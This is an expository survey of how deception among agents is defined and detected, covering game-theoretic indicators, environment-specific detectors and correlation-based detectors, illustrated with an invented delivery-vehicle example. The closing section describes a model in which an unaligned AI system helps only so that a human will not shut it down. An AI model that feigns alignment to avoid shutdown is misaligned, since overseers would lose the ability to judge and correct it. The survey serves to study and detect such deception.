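# Detecting deception among agents in multiagent systems: the main approaches and their assumptions

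## What counts as deception between agents, and what a detector can know

A multiagent system consists of two or more agents that act in the same environment and affect one another. An agent here is anything that observes, decides and acts in pursuit of goals, whether a program, a robot or a person. Trading programs in a market form a multiagent system, as do robots that share a warehouse floor. Each agent usually sees only part of the environment, so agents rely on one another's reports, offers and advice, which gives every sender a chance to mislead. A detector judges whether an agent is misleading others. It can be another agent in the system, a separate program or an outside observer.

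Early designers of multiagent systems had little use for deception detectors because they assumed that agents would cooperate. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, observed that virtually all researchers in distributed artificial intelligence gave their agents identical or non-conflicting goals. The researchers used several agents to finish a task faster or to do more than one agent could, and often a single team designed the whole system. Agents in such a system pass on data and carry out requests as a matter of course. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the "benevolent agent assumption" and argued that it fails outside the laboratory. Automated secretaries that arrange a meeting for two different owners serve different interests, and even robots that build a space station together will have small conflicts when fuel runs low.

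Their own framework did not yet allow for lies, because agents could make binding promises and had to keep any deal they struck. Researchers began to study deception when they also dropped the assumption that agents know one another's situation. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, analysed negotiation in a simple world of movable blocks and showed that lying benefits the liar in some encounters. *The case of the lying postman*, on the same kind of negotiation, remarks that much earlier research had assumed complete knowledge, truthful agents, or both. Such assumptions persisted, and Santos and Li (2010), in *On Deception Detection in Multiagent Systems*, still objected that the benevolence assumption is "rarely valid in the real world".

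The following invented example will recur. Five delivery vehicles, A to E, belong to five firms and serve the same town. They can reach it by a short road over a pass that snow sometimes closes, or by a long road through the valley. Each vehicle can see the pass at some point on its round and reports "open" or "closed" on a radio channel that all five hear. Vehicles A to D gain only from accurate reports. Vehicle E gains whenever the others take the valley road, because it then has the pass to itself. On some days E sees that the pass is open but reports that it is closed.

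### The parts of deception, and what resembles it

An agent deceives another when it intentionally causes the other to hold a false belief that it does not hold itself. The philosopher Thomas Carson proposed a similar definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the traditional definition is slightly stricter and requires the deceiver to know or believe that the belief is false. The difference matters if E has not looked at the pass, has no opinion on the matter, and reports "closed" because the report suits it. If the pass is open and the others believe the report, E has deceived them on Carson's definition but not on the traditional one. Philosophers call this sort of indifferent assertion bullshit, after Harry Frankfurt's essay. A detector that looks for conflicts between what an agent believes and what it reports will miss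 it, because E has no belief about whether the pass is open for its report to contradict.

Lying and deceiving overlap but are not the same. A lie requires a statement, but the statement need not be believed. If E falsely reports that the pass is closed, and A has just driven over it and disbelieves the report, E has lied to A without deceiving it. Deception has to succeed, but it doesn't require a lie, or even a statement. E could park across the approach road with its hazard lights on, or truthfully report that snow is falling on the pass in the hope that the others will infer a closure. True but misleading statements are a serious problem for detection, because a detector that only compares each report with the facts will accept them all.

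Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviewed attempts to write such definitions in logic and found none for deception that met every condition drawn from the philosophical literature. A compact attempt, due to Barry O'Neill, reads as follows for deceiver E, target A and proposition p, where B stands for "believes" and I for "intends that":

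I_E B_A p ∧ B_E ¬p ∧ B_A p

Under the formula, E deceives A about p if E intends A to believe p, E believes that p is false, and A believes p. By Heidenreich's criteria, the formula lacks a link between the deceiver and the belief. Suppose a roadside sign has already convinced A that the pass is closed, and E's report never reaches A. E meets the formula's conditions but has deceived nobody. Several philosophers therefore require that the deceiver bring about the evidence on which the target relies. Heidenreich also requires that the deceiver address the target, but the Encyclopedia's entry rejects this condition because one can deceive an eavesdropper. The entry's view is more useful for an open radio channel, where E may address its report to B in order to deceive A.

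Several innocent events look the same on the channel as deception, and the simplest is error. If ice covers B's camera and B reports an open pass as closed, B believes its own report. Some philosophers would still say that B deceived the others by mistake, but many use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for the rest. Detection requires that distinction because the remedy for B is a new camera.

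Misinformation is false information that an agent passes on without intent to deceive. If C repeats E's deceptive report in good faith, C's message is identical to one a deceiver would send. The other agents are still deceived, but by E rather than C, so a detector that examines only the last sender will flag the wrong agent.

An agent can contradict its earlier report and still be sincere. If D reports "open" at dawn and "closed" at noon, snow may have fallen in between, or D may have taken a better look. A detector can treat inconsistency over time as a sign of deceit only if it has some estimate of how fast the world changes and how fast honest agents learn.

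Whether silence can count as deception is disputed. In a 1977 article, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted as deception not only causing a false belief but also allowing one to continue, and even keeping someone from a true belief. Critics reply that keeping someone from a true belief produces ignorance, which is different from error. If E sees that a pass is open and says nothing to agents that have no view about it, E has merely withheld information. If they believe an outdated report that the pass is closed, and E keeps quiet so that they go on believing it, the case is much closer to deception. The communication protocol can settle whether silence is deceptive. If the five firms have agreed to report only closures, silence means "open", so a vehicle that stays silent about a closed pass has in effect made a false report.

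### Two formal accounts

Building or detecting a deceptive agent requires a definition of "belief" and "intent" for machines. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) give their agents explicit beliefs and desires, written as logical statements in a programming language for agents. They define deception as one agent's intention to make another believe something that the first believes to be false, in order to achieve some further goal. Under this definition, an attempt counts as deception even if it fails. They consider it successful when the target comes to hold the false belief that the deceiver intended, where "false" means false according to the deceiver.

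The account rests on theory of mind, which is an agent's model of what another agent believes, wants and intends. The model can be a stored set of assumptions about the other's beliefs ("theory-theory" in psychology), or the agent can simulate the other's reasoning from the other's position. The deceiver of Sarkadi and colleagues does both. Applied to the road example, this means E knows that A would infer from a barrier across the road that the pass is closed. E tests each available message on its model of A and finds that "barrier" leads to the conclusion E wants, while "no barrier" does not. E then estimates its chance of success by multiplying A's trust in E, E's skill at reading that trust, and E's confidence in its model of A. In Sarkadi and colleagues' worked example, these values are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, giving about 0.26. A "cautious" deceiver requires at least 0.75 and therefore tells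 the truth, while a "reckless" one requires only 0.25 and lies.

The target in the example is "sceptical", meaning that it accepts an answer only if its trust reaches 0.75 and otherwise believes the opposite. It therefore arrives at the truth when the reckless deceiver lies, but when the cautious deceiver answers honestly, it wrongly concludes that there is a barrier, as the deceiver would have liked. Sarkadi and colleagues call this second outcome "unintended deception", although it is not deception by their own definition, which requires intent. The error comes from the target's rule, because a target that thinks a report is 70% likely to be honest has reason to be somewhat cautious but no reason to believe the opposite.

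*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a definition meant to also cover agents that learn their behaviour and have no readable list of beliefs. The paper represents an interaction as a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what causes or informs what. It infers belief and intention from the agents' policies, the rules by which they choose actions based on what they have observed. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. An agent intends to bring about an outcome if that outcome was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the outcome already been guaranteed. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition when S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the proposition,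 the proposition is false, and S does not believe it.

The main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only it knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and chooses whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In one equilibrium (a pair of policies where neither player gains by changing only its own), the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending but would earn only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. Since both types defend, the target is right nine times in ten if it doesn't attack. When the signaller is weak, the target acts as though it were strong and would have attacked had it known otherwise,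 so it holds a false belief in the required sense. The weak signaller's defence meets all the conditions for deception, because it also defends in order to prevent the attack and, since it would defend whatever its strength, its action does not express a belief that it is strong.

Ward and colleagues test the definition on two cases that resemble deception. In the first, a submarine sends the true position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the receiver forms a false belief that the sender did not intend. In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate makes a wrong call but believes it. Neither case is deception under the definition, which agrees with ordinary usage.

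Whether the war game itself involves deception is more debatable. A target that reasons in probabilities gives the signaller a 90% chance of being strong both before and after the signaller defends, because both types defend. The target learns nothing from the defence, and its estimate is exactly right. Ward and colleagues call it deceived because they equate belief with acting as if certain, though they acknowledge that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than a graded one. They also concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. In the road example, for instance, E might report "closed" out of habit, even on days when the others have already chosen the valley. By the test as worded, E would then have no intention to influence them, though the report harms them on every other day.

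A detector needs different evidence under each account. Under Sarkadi and colleagues' account, it needs access to what E believes and wants, or a good reconstruction of both, and deception presupposes that E has a model of A's mind. Ward and colleagues deliberately avoid ascribing theory of mind to a machine, so their definition can apply to an agent that has only learned that some reports are rewarded. However, their definition requires the detector to know how agents would have behaved in circumstances that did not arise. The detector can sometimes approximate this by comparing what an agent reports with what it does. For example, E might report that the pass is closed and then drive over it, which a vehicle that believed the report would not do.

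### What agents know about the world and about one another

Whether A can catch E depends on what A knows independently of E. Shared knowledge here means overlap in what agents know or believe, which makes it possible to compare one agent's report with another's or predict one from the other. If A and E both saw the pass within the last hour, A can check E's report. Neither vehicle needs to know about the overlap, and an outside observer who collects the reports may be the only one who sees it.

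Common knowledge is far more demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines it using mutual knowledge, which holds when every agent in a group knows a proposition p. If K¹(p) means "everyone knows p", K²(p) means "everyone knows K¹(p)", and so on, then p is common knowledge when every member of this sequence holds. If each vehicle has privately seen that the pass is open, the fact is mutual knowledge, but A may think that it alone knows. The fact becomes common knowledge when a bulletin announces it on the open channel and all the vehicles hear it and know that the others hear it.

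The difference is real even when the announcement contains nothing new. In a well-known puzzle, several diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face except his own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly. If two are messy, each of them could already see one messy face. But only after the announcement can each reason that the other would have wiped his face at the first ring if he were the only messy one. When neither does, both wipe their faces at the second. The upper levels also matter for deception. If it is common knowledge that the pass is open, a lie about it is hopeless. If the others know it only privately, E may not realise that they know, and A, on hearing E's report, may not realise that B has also seen through it.

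Game theory also distinguishes complete information from perfect information. In a game of complete information, every agent knows the possible actions and payoffs of all agents, and game theorists usually add that this is common knowledge. In a game of perfect information, agents move in turn, observe every earlier move and remember the whole history. Chess has both properties. Poker has complete but not perfect information, because the players know the rules and the stakes but not one another's cards. Haggling in the open over a used car has perfect but not complete information, because each side hears every offer but doesn't know what the car is worth to the other.

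Complete information removes much of E's advantage. If A to D know that E profits from an empty pass, they can disregard its reports of closure without having seen the pass themselves. Their situation is harder when they know that some vehicle may profit but not which one. Incomplete information also comes in degrees. *Negotiation with incomplete information about worth* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1993) studies agents whose goals are common knowledge but for whom the value each places on its goals is private.

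Game theorists commonly handle incomplete information with a method that John Harsanyi introduced in the late 1960s. The modeller lists the possible types of each agent, where a type describes the agent's private characteristics, such as its payoffs or its role. An imaginary chance move at the start of the game draws the types from a probability distribution called the prior. The prior is common knowledge, but each agent learns only its own type. As an agent observes what the others do, it updates its beliefs about their types by Bayes' rule. This method turns uncertainty about payoffs into uncertainty about an unseen first move, so the game becomes one of complete but imperfect information, which standard methods can solve.

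The device replaces one strong assumption with another. The agents no longer need to know one another's payoffs, but they must agree on how likely each possible set of payoffs is. In the war game, for example, the target holds back only because it thinks a strong signaller is more likely than a weak one. If its own estimate were 0.4 instead of 0.9, it would attack on seeing a defence, even if a weak signaller had bluffed on the assumption that the estimate was 0.9. An outside detector that uses the wrong prior will misjudge both agents. The rules of a board game with hidden roles supply the prior, since everyone knows how many traitors there are, but agents on a road that any firm's vehicle may join have no such shared source.

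The list of agent types a detector considers matters as much as the probabilities it assigns to them. If a type starts with a probability of zero, Bayes' rule cannot raise it, however many false reports come in. The benevolence assumption gives zero prior probability to agents with a motive to deceive, so a detector that relies on it must treat every falsehood as an error.

### Why most alarms may be false

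Even a detector with a sound model of the agents faces a problem of arithmetic. Suppose that E lies in one report out of four and that A to D never lie. With equal numbers of reports from all five, 5% of the reports are deceptive. Suppose further that a detector flags 80% of deceptive reports (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones (its false positive rate). The share of flagged reports that really are deceptive is

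(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30.

In a run of 1,000 reports, 50 are deceptive and the detector catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest ones, so 95 of its 135 alarms are false. The detector classifies 895 of the 1,000 reports correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of reports that are deceptive. If E lied every time, the base rate would be 20% and two flags in three would be correct. If E lied in one report out of twenty, the base rate would fall to 1% and only about 7% of flags would be correct. The lies of an agent that rarely deceives are therefore hard to tell apart from the detector's false positives. The remedy is usually to lower the false positive rate. At the original base rate of 5%, the false positive rate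 would have to drop from 10% to about 4% for half of the flags to be correct. A perfect hit rate would raise the share of correct flags only to about 34% if the false positive rate stayed at 10%.

Judging agents instead of single reports helps more. Each vehicle sends 200 of the same 1,000 reports. The detector flags each honest vehicle about 20 times and E about 55 times, 40 for its lies and 15 for honest reports. No single flag proves much, but the totals set E apart. This holds as long as the false alarms are spread evenly across the honest vehicles. If B's iced camera keeps producing reports that the detector flags, B's total will climb as well, and we can't tell from the count alone whether a vehicle has a poor instrument or a motive to deceive.

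Human judgement is hard to use as a benchmark for detectors. Santos and Li note that people on average detect deception at a rate only slightly above chance, and that training does little to improve them. They also note that psychological studies have typically relied on facial expressions, gestures and movements. A radio message from a delivery vehicle has none of these, which is one reason they looked at how each agent's opinions correlate with those of the others.

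## How the detection methods are sorted into three families

Detection methods can be sorted into three families by what each needs before it can run. This is the most practical classification for anyone choosing a detector, because a method is useless where its inputs are missing. For example, a detector that looks for correlations between vehicles needs a record of their reports but no knowledge of the roads or weather. Other detectors need the full rules of a game, or a list of who profits from whose mistakes. Researchers have not agreed on how to classify these methods. Piazza (2026), in *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, still finds no comprehensive framework for analysing deceptive agents and sets out to build one.

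| Family | Question it answers | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability-based indicators | Could this agent deceive, and would it gain? | Who knows what, and who gains from whose decisions | A warning about an agent or a situation |
| Environment-dependent models | Does its behaviour fit a deceiver's in this known environment? | A model of one environment, and the agent's behaviour in it | A probable type or role, or a verdict on a policy |
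| Knowledge-domain-independent models | Does its report depart from what its own past and similar agents predict? | Past and present reports from several agents | A measure of how unexpected the report is |

### What each family needs and delivers

A detector can compute a vulnerability-based indicator before any agent has said anything. In the road example, A could list the vehicles that sometimes see the pass when nobody else does, and the vehicles that gain when the others take the valley. Only E is on both lists. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (2018) similarly requires that the deceiver know something the target does not, understand the target's goals, and be able to predict how the target will respond to a message. The paper's game divides the possible values of the private information into those where deception can work and those where it cannot.

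Reading the rules of an environment can also reveal a vulnerability before any agent exploits it. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews learning agents that can give one another rewards, a mechanism meant to encourage cooperation. In Harvest, one test game, agents collect apples that grow back according to how many remain nearby. Chelărescu points out that an agent with unlimited rewards to give could reward the others for exploring less and keep most of the apples for itself.

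An indicator of this kind gives A a reason to watch E, but A can't use it to identify which of E's reports are false. E is honest in three reports out of four, and its motive and opportunity may look the same each time. The warning is still valuable to a target that has not considered deception at all, a situation Sarkadi (2018) calls an "unknown unknown" in *Deception*.

Environment-dependent models also use the agent's behaviour, along with some account of how honest and deceptive agents act in one particular setting. This account can require extremely detailed information. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) turned the definition of deception from structural causal games into a program. Its inputs are the whole game, both agents' policies, a policy known to be safe for comparison, and the proposition at issue. The program checks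 every possible outcome of the chance events and returns "deceptive" if any of them meets the definition, so it misses no deception within the game. But Sahbane and colleagues ran it on two tiny games with a single time step, and they acknowledge that an exhaustive search may become intractable in larger ones.

Other models in this family make weaker assumptions. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) assumes that players know the set of possible policies but not which one each player follows. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023), each team member works out what it would have done in a teammate's position and trusts the teammate less if it acted differently. This requires the members to share a policy, or at least to have access to one another's.

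A detector can also learn its model of the environment from examples. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on labelled games of Avalon, in which two secretly "Evil" players out of five try to sabotage the group's quests. The resulting detector is still specific to Avalon. For example, the training labels rely on a rule that if a two-person quest fails, an investigator who took part must name the other participant as Evil. This inference works because Good players never sabotage a quest in Avalon, but it would fail in a warehouse where honest robots sometimes drop things. Saad and colleagues also tested their detector on Avalon games played by people, but not on deception outside the game.

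Many environment-dependent models predict an agent's role, but knowing the role is not enough to tell which of the agent's statements are false. An Evil player in Avalon may let a quest succeed to protect its cover and say only true things in that round. A detector that labels this player Evil is correct, but the other players still have to decide which of its statements to believe.

Knowledge-domain-independent models do not use a description of the environment. Johnson and Santos (2004), in *Detecting Deception in Intelligent Systems I*, proposed detecting deception from correlations between the agents in a system, an approach that Santos and Li later took. Suppose that before E had any reason to lie, it agreed with B about the pass on 95 mornings out of 100. If B now reports "open", the detector predicts with high confidence that E will too, so a report of "closed" from E contradicts the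 prediction. The calculation would be the same if the reports were 1 and 0, or if they concerned a medical diagnosis instead of the pass.

The example depends on a period in which E was honest. Li and Santos (2012), in *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, assume that their training data contain no deception. Their simulation also has ample data, with 29 honest agents to compare with one deceiver and 100 past runs for each agent. The method measures surprise, which an honest change of mind can also cause, so Li and Santos look for further patterns that might separate deception from misinformation.

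### Borderline cases

A vulnerability-based indicator and an environment-dependent model may use the same table of payoffs, but only the model also uses the agent's own behaviour. In the war game of Ward and colleagues, the payoffs alone show that a weak signaller gains by defending if the target then holds back. This potential gain is a vulnerability-based indicator. The target uses an environment-dependent model when it sees the signaller retreat and revises its estimate of the signaller's strength.

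Piazza and Behzadan's method resembles a correlation detector because both evaluate an agent by what similar agents would do. However, their method compares the agent's action with the output of a policy trained for one task, and it requires an estimate of how valuable each action is in that task. A new task requires a new policy and new estimates. For a new subject, a correlation detector would need only a new record of reports, which builds up as the agents talk.

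Li and Santos's own model shows that independence from expert knowledge has limits. They look for two discrepancies in a speaker's arguments: "inconsistency", a departure from what this speaker would normally believe, and "untruthfulness", a departure from what an honest person would believe in order to reach the same conclusion. They write that judging inconsistency requires familiarity with the speaker, while judging untruthfulness requires "some knowledge of the topic domain". They can still describe the model as "independent of the domain knowledge" because that knowledge comes from other agents. The detector compares the speaker with agents that reached the same conclusion and are presumed honest. If those agents share a mistake, the detector cannot identify it.

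A reputation system is harder to place. It turns the record of an agent's past dealings into a score that others consult before they trust that agent. Johnson and Santos wrote in 2004 that most work on deception among agents focused on building trust through a history of interaction, and they proposed correlations as a new method. A reputation system needs no expert knowledge, so by that criterion it belongs with the knowledge-domain-independent models. If E reports "open" and A gets over the pass, A can give E a good mark without understanding why passes close.

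But a reputation system has to observe outcomes, and someone has to decide what counts as a good one, which depends on the environment. The system may also miss the outcomes that would expose a lie. If E falsely reports that the pass is closed and the others believe it, they take the valley and don't see that the pass is open, whereas if E truthfully reports that it is open, they drive over it and confirm the report. E's reputation may therefore rise because of its honest reports while its successful lies go unrecorded, unless another vehicle sees the pass in time. A correlation detector also needs a second report about the pass, but it does not need anyone to have tested either report.

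Reputation systems therefore fit better with other methods that check reports against outcomes. Lack of expert knowledge is too loose a criterion by itself for the third family, which must also be defined by the evidence that replaces that knowledge. For a correlation detector, that evidence consists only of other reports.

### Other ways to sort the methods

Sarkadi divides artificial intelligence research into two paradigms. A model-driven system interprets evidence using beliefs about the world and about other agents, while a data-driven system draws conclusions from the evidence alone. Sarkadi considers the data-driven approach unsuitable for studying deception because it is limited to behaviour. If you hate tea but drink it in front of a friend every day to make her think you like it, she will reasonably conclude that you do. Sarkadi argues that she would interpret the same behaviour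 differently if she knew your intention.

The example shows that a deceiver can stage its behaviour, but it is less convincing as an argument for models, because a detector cannot observe intentions directly. A friend who reasons with a model must infer your intention from the same cups of tea and some idea of why you might pretend. More data could help her just as much, such as a colleague telling her that you order coffee whenever she is away.

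Sarkadi's division into model-driven and data-driven methods also doesn't match the three families. Game-theoretic indicators are model-driven and correlation detectors are largely data-driven, but the Avalon detector has features of both. It learns from examples that contain written reasoning about what each player believes and what the strongest suspects want others to believe. Calling it data-driven would group it with the correlation detectors, although it is tied to one game and they are not, so the label is little help in judging whether a detector will work elsewhere.

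Li and Santos sort detection methods by where researchers look for traces of deception. In their account, some researchers classify types of deception and devise a counter-strategy for each, while others search for verbal and non-verbal cues in what the deceiver communicates. Li and Santos add a third family, which examines the reasoning by which a deceiver chooses its arguments. They hold that a deceiver can easily hide cues through careful wording, and that the question often dictates the wording anyway. For example, an answer to "Did you go to class today?" begins with "Yes, I" or "No, I" whether or not it is true. Disguising its reasoning would take a deceiver much more mental effort, because it would have to consider what the listener believes about its intentions.

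This argument is about people and may not apply to programs. The extra effort may not strain a program, and the deceivers in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* already model what other players believe about them. Vulnerability-based indicators also don't clearly fit the classification, since they apply before there is any communication or reasoning to examine. The Avalon detector fits under both of the older headings, because Saad and colleagues combine the players' words with a taxonomy of 37 tactics.

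Other classifications sort detectors by how and when they operate. Piazza and Behzadan use a scheme from a 2021 survey by Prorok and colleagues, which groups defences by whether they act before, during or after a disturbance. They place their own defence in the second group because it updates trust while the agents are working. Chelărescu describes two ways to examine a suspected agent. A detector can repeatedly probe the agent's policy and classify its behaviour, assuming that an agent identified as a transgressor will remain one, or it can communicate with the agent over a low-overhead channel and classify it from the exchange. Chelărescu calls probing highly unethical because it means creating temptations to see whether the agent gives in. These distinctions help with running a detector, but they do not show what information a detector needs.

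### Two meanings of "domain-independent"

Research on deceptive text divides detectors into single-domain and domain-independent ones. The term "domain-independent" is easy to confuse with Li and Santos's claim. *Data Quality and Linguistic Cues for Domain-independent Deception Detection* (2022) defines "domains of deception" as the different forms that deception takes, with their different goals, such as phishing emails and fictitious reviews. A single-domain detector handles one form, while a domain-independent detector is meant to handle many. The argument for domain-independent detectors is partly practical, because developers can build a single-domain detector only after a new form of deception has appeared, and running many detectors takes more time or more hardware.

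For Li and Santos, the domain is the subject under discussion, such as medicine or law. Text researchers use the word differently, and would call a phishing filter single-domain even if the emails it catches concern banks, parcels and taxes. A correlation detector that monitors a panel of medical advisers does not depend on medical knowledge, but this independence does not enable it to recognise phishing. The term "knowledge-domain-independent" refers only to independence from the subject.

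Neither kind of independence implies the other. E's report is just the word "closed", which is the same whether it is true or false, so a text classifier has no wording to analyse. A correlation detector can still compare it with the other vehicles' reports. A phishing email from an unknown sender gives the text classifier plenty of wording, but a correlation detector has no history to predict that sender's honest messages from.

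## Signs that deception is possible and would pay

A detector can examine an agent's situation even if it has never heard from that agent. Vulnerability-based indicators cover four features of the situation: the speaker knows something the target does not, the target cannot verify the speaker's claim before acting on it, their goals conflict, and the target's choice affects the speaker's payoff. If any of these is missing, a lie will probably fail or isn't worth telling. Suppose C competes with A for customers but earns the same whichever road A takes. Their goals conflict, but C gains nothing by misleading A about the pass.

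Whether these features are present can depend on the facts. When the pass is open, A to D want to use it and E wants them in the valley. When snow has closed it, all five are better off in the valley, so E has no reason to lie. E can therefore gain by falsely reporting that the pass is closed, but not by falsely reporting that it is open. This means A can believe E when it reports that the pass is open, and only needs to be suspicious when E reports that it is closed.

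### The break-even point for a lie

Suppose that a false "closed" gains E 4 if nobody checks it, and costs E 10 if somebody does, perhaps because the other firms then shut E out of the channel. An honest report gains nothing. If p is the chance of a check, E's expected gain from lying is

4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p.

Suppose an agent gains 4 if its lie goes undetected and loses 10 if it is caught. Lying benefits the agent on average while p, the chance of being caught, is below 4/14, or about 29%. For a gain g and a loss c, the break-even chance is g/(g + c), so doubling the loss to 20 lowers it to about 17%.

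Scepticism also lowers the break-even chance. The calculation above assumes that the other agents believe every report they don't check. If they believe only half of E's reports, E gains an average of 2 from an unchecked lie, and the break-even chance again falls to about 17%.

A check can happen without anyone organising it, because another vehicle may drive within sight of the pass. If each of the other four has an independent 8% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 28.4%, and E gains slightly on average by lying. At 9% each, the combined chance is 31.4%, and E no longer gains. But E may know how the chance of a check varies from day to day. If the others check on 40% of days overall but on only 10% of foggy days, E still gains 2.6 on average from each lie it tells in the fog. An indicator based on the yearly average would miss this incentive.

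### Testing a table of payoffs

In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) turned two of the four features into a test that a program can run on a table of payoffs. They wrote it for a robot deciding whether to deceive, such as one that hides from soldiers in one of three corridors and could leave muddy tracks leading to another. A potential target can use the same test to judge whether the robot might deceive it.

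The test computes two numbers, interdependence and correspondence. Interdependence measures how much each side's payoff depends on what the other does. Correspondence is positive when the two sides tend to gain together and negative when one gains at the other's expense. In Wagner and Arkin's examples, a situation warrants deception if interdependence is above 0.66 and correspondence is below −0.33. The prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, scores 0.8 and −0.8, so it warrants deception. A "trust" game, where cooperation is best for both unless one expects the other to refuse, doesn't meet the test because its scores are 1.0 and 0.2.

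Wagner and Arkin leave the thresholds to be set for each application, and a detector's designer would have to do the same. They also list a purely competitive game as one that warrants deception, although its interdependence of 0.5 does not meet the threshold in their own rule.

In a simulation with 1,000 random payoff tables, 19.1% passed the test. In those cases, an agent that deceived its partner earned significantly more on average than one that never did, even when the deception worked only 80% of the time. The simulation shows that the test picks out situations where a successful lie would be profitable, but not how often a lie would succeed, because Wagner and Arkin fixed the success rate in advance. They describe their conditions as "necessary but not sufficient", because the robot also needs some action that would mislead its partner. The test also doesn't account for the chance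 that a lie will be checked, so lying may not be worth the risk even in a situation that passes.

### Where a false report can mislead

A payoff table also leaves out how a target interprets a report from a speaker with a known motive. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* models this with a sender and a receiver. The sender knows the state, a number θ between 0 and 1, and sends a report r of its value. The receiver sees r and makes a guess, a, of the state. One of the paper's applications is a false GPS signal, where the sender knows a drone's true coordinates and the drone must decide which coordinates to believe. In the road example, θ could be the depth of snow on the pass, with E as the sender and A as the receiver.

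Each player tries to keep its costs low:

receiver's cost = (a − θ)²

sender's cost = (a − θ − b)² + k(r − θ)²

Only the sender knows θ, but both players know everything else about the game. The receiver wants to guess θ accurately, while the sender wants the guess to be too high by b, which measures their conflict of interest. Misreporting θ lowers the sender's payoff, and k sets by how much.

In equilibrium, E exaggerates even when the snow is light, and A works out the true depth anyway. This is possible because E sends a different report for each depth, so A can read the report backwards. The exaggerated report rises with the true depth at the rate

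dr/dθ = b / (k(r − θ)).

With b = 1/8 and k = 0.1, a report of 0.5 means a true depth of about 0.09, and a report of 0.8 means about 0.21. E can't profitably stop exaggerating, because A would take a truthful report of 0.09 to mean almost no snow. The paper calls this range of depths an undeceivable region.

Exaggeration eventually runs out of room, because no report can exceed 1. When the state is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, this happens at the cut-off

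θ̂ = 1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b)),

which is 0.3117 for the values above. For greater depths, E sends the top report whatever the exact depth, and A can't read it backwards. This is the deceivable region. The cut-off only limits how far the undeceivable region can extend, and E may start sending the top report at a lower depth if that is no more costly than continuing to exaggerate by degrees. In another of the paper's examples, k is only 1/64 and the cut-off is 0.06, but E sends the top report at every depth and no undeceivable region is left.

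Heavier penalties for misreporting help A. They raise the cut-off to 0.80 when k is five times b and to 0.90 when k is ten times b, but the cut-off never reaches 1.

In the deceivable region, A can also investigate. In the example with k = 1/64, E always reports the maximum but words the report in one of two ways, so A learns whether the depth is above or below 1/4. A then looks for evidence of which half of that range contains the depth. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, A's expected cost falls from about 0.04 to 0.02. Investigating would be wasted in an undeceivable region, where A already knows the answer.

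"Deceivable" is a rather strong word for what happens to A. A knows that the top report covers a range of depths and guesses the middle of that range, so its belief is vague but not false. If deception means causing a false belief, E has come closer to withholding information than to deceiving A. Nearly all of E's reports in the undeceivable region are literally false, so a detector that compared reports with the facts would flag them even though they mislead nobody.

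### An incentive to deceive

What A can see for itself before it decides also matters. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, represent this in a multi-agent influence model, a graph like those in their later work on structural causal games. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding. The 2022 paper defines an incentive to deceive but not deception itself, and its definition doesn't require a concept of belief or intention.

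The definition starts from an equilibrium and builds up in stages for a signaller S, a target T and a fact V:

- S has an incentive to influence T's decision if some worse policy for S would have led T to decide differently, whichever best response T chose.
- S has an incentive to signal V to T if it has an incentive to influence T's decision, but would have none if T observed V directly.
- S has an incentive to deceive T about V if it has an incentive to signal V and T's decision differs from the one T would make after observing V.

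Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not. The system chooses whether to help, and a human who sees the choice decides whether to shut it down. The system gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. It also gains 1 for acting according to its type (helping if aligned, not helping if unaligned) and loses 1 otherwise. The human gains 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or leaving an aligned one on, and loses 1 otherwise.

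The equilibrium under study meets all the conditions for an incentive to deceive. The system always helps, and the human would shut it down only if it refused. An unaligned system earns 9 by helping and −9 by refusing. If the human could observe the system's type, they would shut down the unaligned systems they now keep, and nothing the system did would affect that decision. The system's influence therefore depends on what the human doesn't know.

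The equilibrium in this example is fragile. With even odds that a system is aligned, the human earns 0 on average whether it keeps every system that helped or shuts them all down. If unaligned systems were slightly more common, the human would do better to shut down every system that helped, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. An indicator based on an equilibrium can therefore depend on a small difference in the odds that the agents assign.

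Ward and colleagues also prove that if T observes V before each of its decisions, no agent has an incentive to signal V to T, and so none has an incentive to deceive T about V. This follows because S has an incentive to signal V only if it has an incentive to influence T that would disappear if T observed V. Since T already observes V, adding that observation leaves the model unchanged, so the incentive can't disappear.

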